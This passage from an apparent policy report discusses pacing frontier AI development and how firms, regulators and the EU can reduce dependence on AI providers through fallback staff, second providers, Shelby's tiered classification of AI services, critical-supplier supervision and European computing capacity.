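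Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

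Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short and discusses a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while the waits proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months, about the lower half of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even these delays are upper limits, since older models could continue the research during the waits.

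Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. If that is right, a domestic law would not stop the most important race, which is between the United States and China.

None of these proposals does much to slow adoption directly. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to its own research, so the company could sell a new model to customers on the first day. Slower development of frontier models would give adopters more time to learn each model's faults, but they could still dismiss the staff they would fall back on.

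### Ways to keep a way back

Adopters can reduce their dependence without waiting for developers to agree. The main measures protect against different losses.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff who regularly do the work without AI** | Dependence on one provider and on AI as such | Wages that rivals may not pay |
| **Exit plan** | Dependence on a provider that gives notice | Harm from a sudden stop, or from losing all AI |
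| **Second provider** | Dependence on one provider, even without notice | Shared faults and dependence on AI as such |
| **Supervision of critical suppliers** | The chance that a widely used provider fails | The harm if it fails anyway |
| **Computing centres at home** | Dependence on computers in other countries | Dependence on foreign chips and models, and on AI as such |

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers financial firms a way to decide which services need these measures. A firm can meet the rules for trustworthy AI, which cover whether a system is safe and fair, and still have no way to operate without its AI. Resilience rules cover whether the firm can keep serving customers when a system fails.

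Shelby classifies each AI service by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. A service is *substitutable* if another model or provider could take over, *degradable* if the firm could fall back on people or simpler software, and *irreducible* if the firm has no workable fallback.

- **Tier 1:** critical and irreducible. The board should know about it, and the firm should plan its exit and try to make the service replaceable.
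- **Tier 2:** critical, but substitutable or degradable. The firm should rehearse the switch regularly.
- **Tier 3:** less critical but irreducible. The firm should make sure that important work does not gradually come to rely on it.
- **Tier 4:** less critical and substitutable. Ordinary monitoring is enough.

The classification can change even if the AI stays the same. Shelby puts a customer-service assistant in Tier 2 because the firm still has a staffed contact centre. If the firm cuts those staff, as the invented call centre did when it dismissed 90 people, the assistant moves towards Tier 1. Shelby says that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", so the firm must keep the staff, maintain their skills and have them practise.

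Shelby also wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a service may become before they treat it as having failed. This threshold covers the gradual decline that the measure *L* leaves out. The threshold is harder to apply to a rented model, because the provider may change the model without notice.

Tier 2 can include both a service with a second AI provider and a service with trained staff, but only the staff would help if all AI services stopped. Firms that want protection from such an outage should record the two kinds of fallback separately. Firms also grade themselves, so an insurer's grade may reflect a delay that the insurer can tolerate but its customers cannot.

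Exit plans are most useful when a provider gives notice. Software that can connect to several models makes switching easier, but the Pentagon still needed seven months to replace Claude. A firm should therefore switch one service and measure how long it takes, instead of estimating from the contract. A second provider also protects a firm if the first stops suddenly, unless both fail together. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok failed together on 3 September.

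### Rules for suppliers that everyone uses

Regulators can see how many banks rely on the same model, which a single bank cannot. In finance, they already have powers over suppliers whose failure would affect the whole sector. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage and test their technology, including AI, and lets European authorities supervise critical suppliers directly. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers, which must then follow rules from the Bank of England and the financial regulators.

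The European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It has 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run AI models for customers. Google also develops AI, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected Britain's Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical.

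Supervising the cloud companies covers some failures of AI services, such as a power cut at a data centre, but not a developer's decision to change a model, raise its price or restrict its use. Designating the developers would bring their testing and recovery plans under supervision, but would not necessarily stop them from withdrawing a service. Designation could also make banks more confident in AI and more willing to cut staff. Regulators could offset this by requiring banks to show that they can keep essential services running without AI, not only with a different provider.

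### European computing capacity

The European Union also wants to depend less on foreign companies. It plans several AI "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If a foreign government or company cut off access to its data centres, European hospitals and banks could move some of their work to the gigafactories.

How much this helps depends on which models the centres run. An American model run in a European centre is still subject to its developer's conditions. A European model, or one whose developer lets anyone download and run it, would give users more independence. The chips would probably still come from American designers and Asian factories. But chips already installed keep working if new deliveries stop, so Europe would have time to find another supplier.

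The centres can be a useful fallback without replacing all foreign AI. Suppose they could supply 20% of the computing that Europeans use for AI, and essential services need 10%. Europe could keep those services running through a complete cut-off if it had already decided which services come first and tested moving them to the centres. Without such a plan, commercial customers might already be using all the capacity when the cut-off came.
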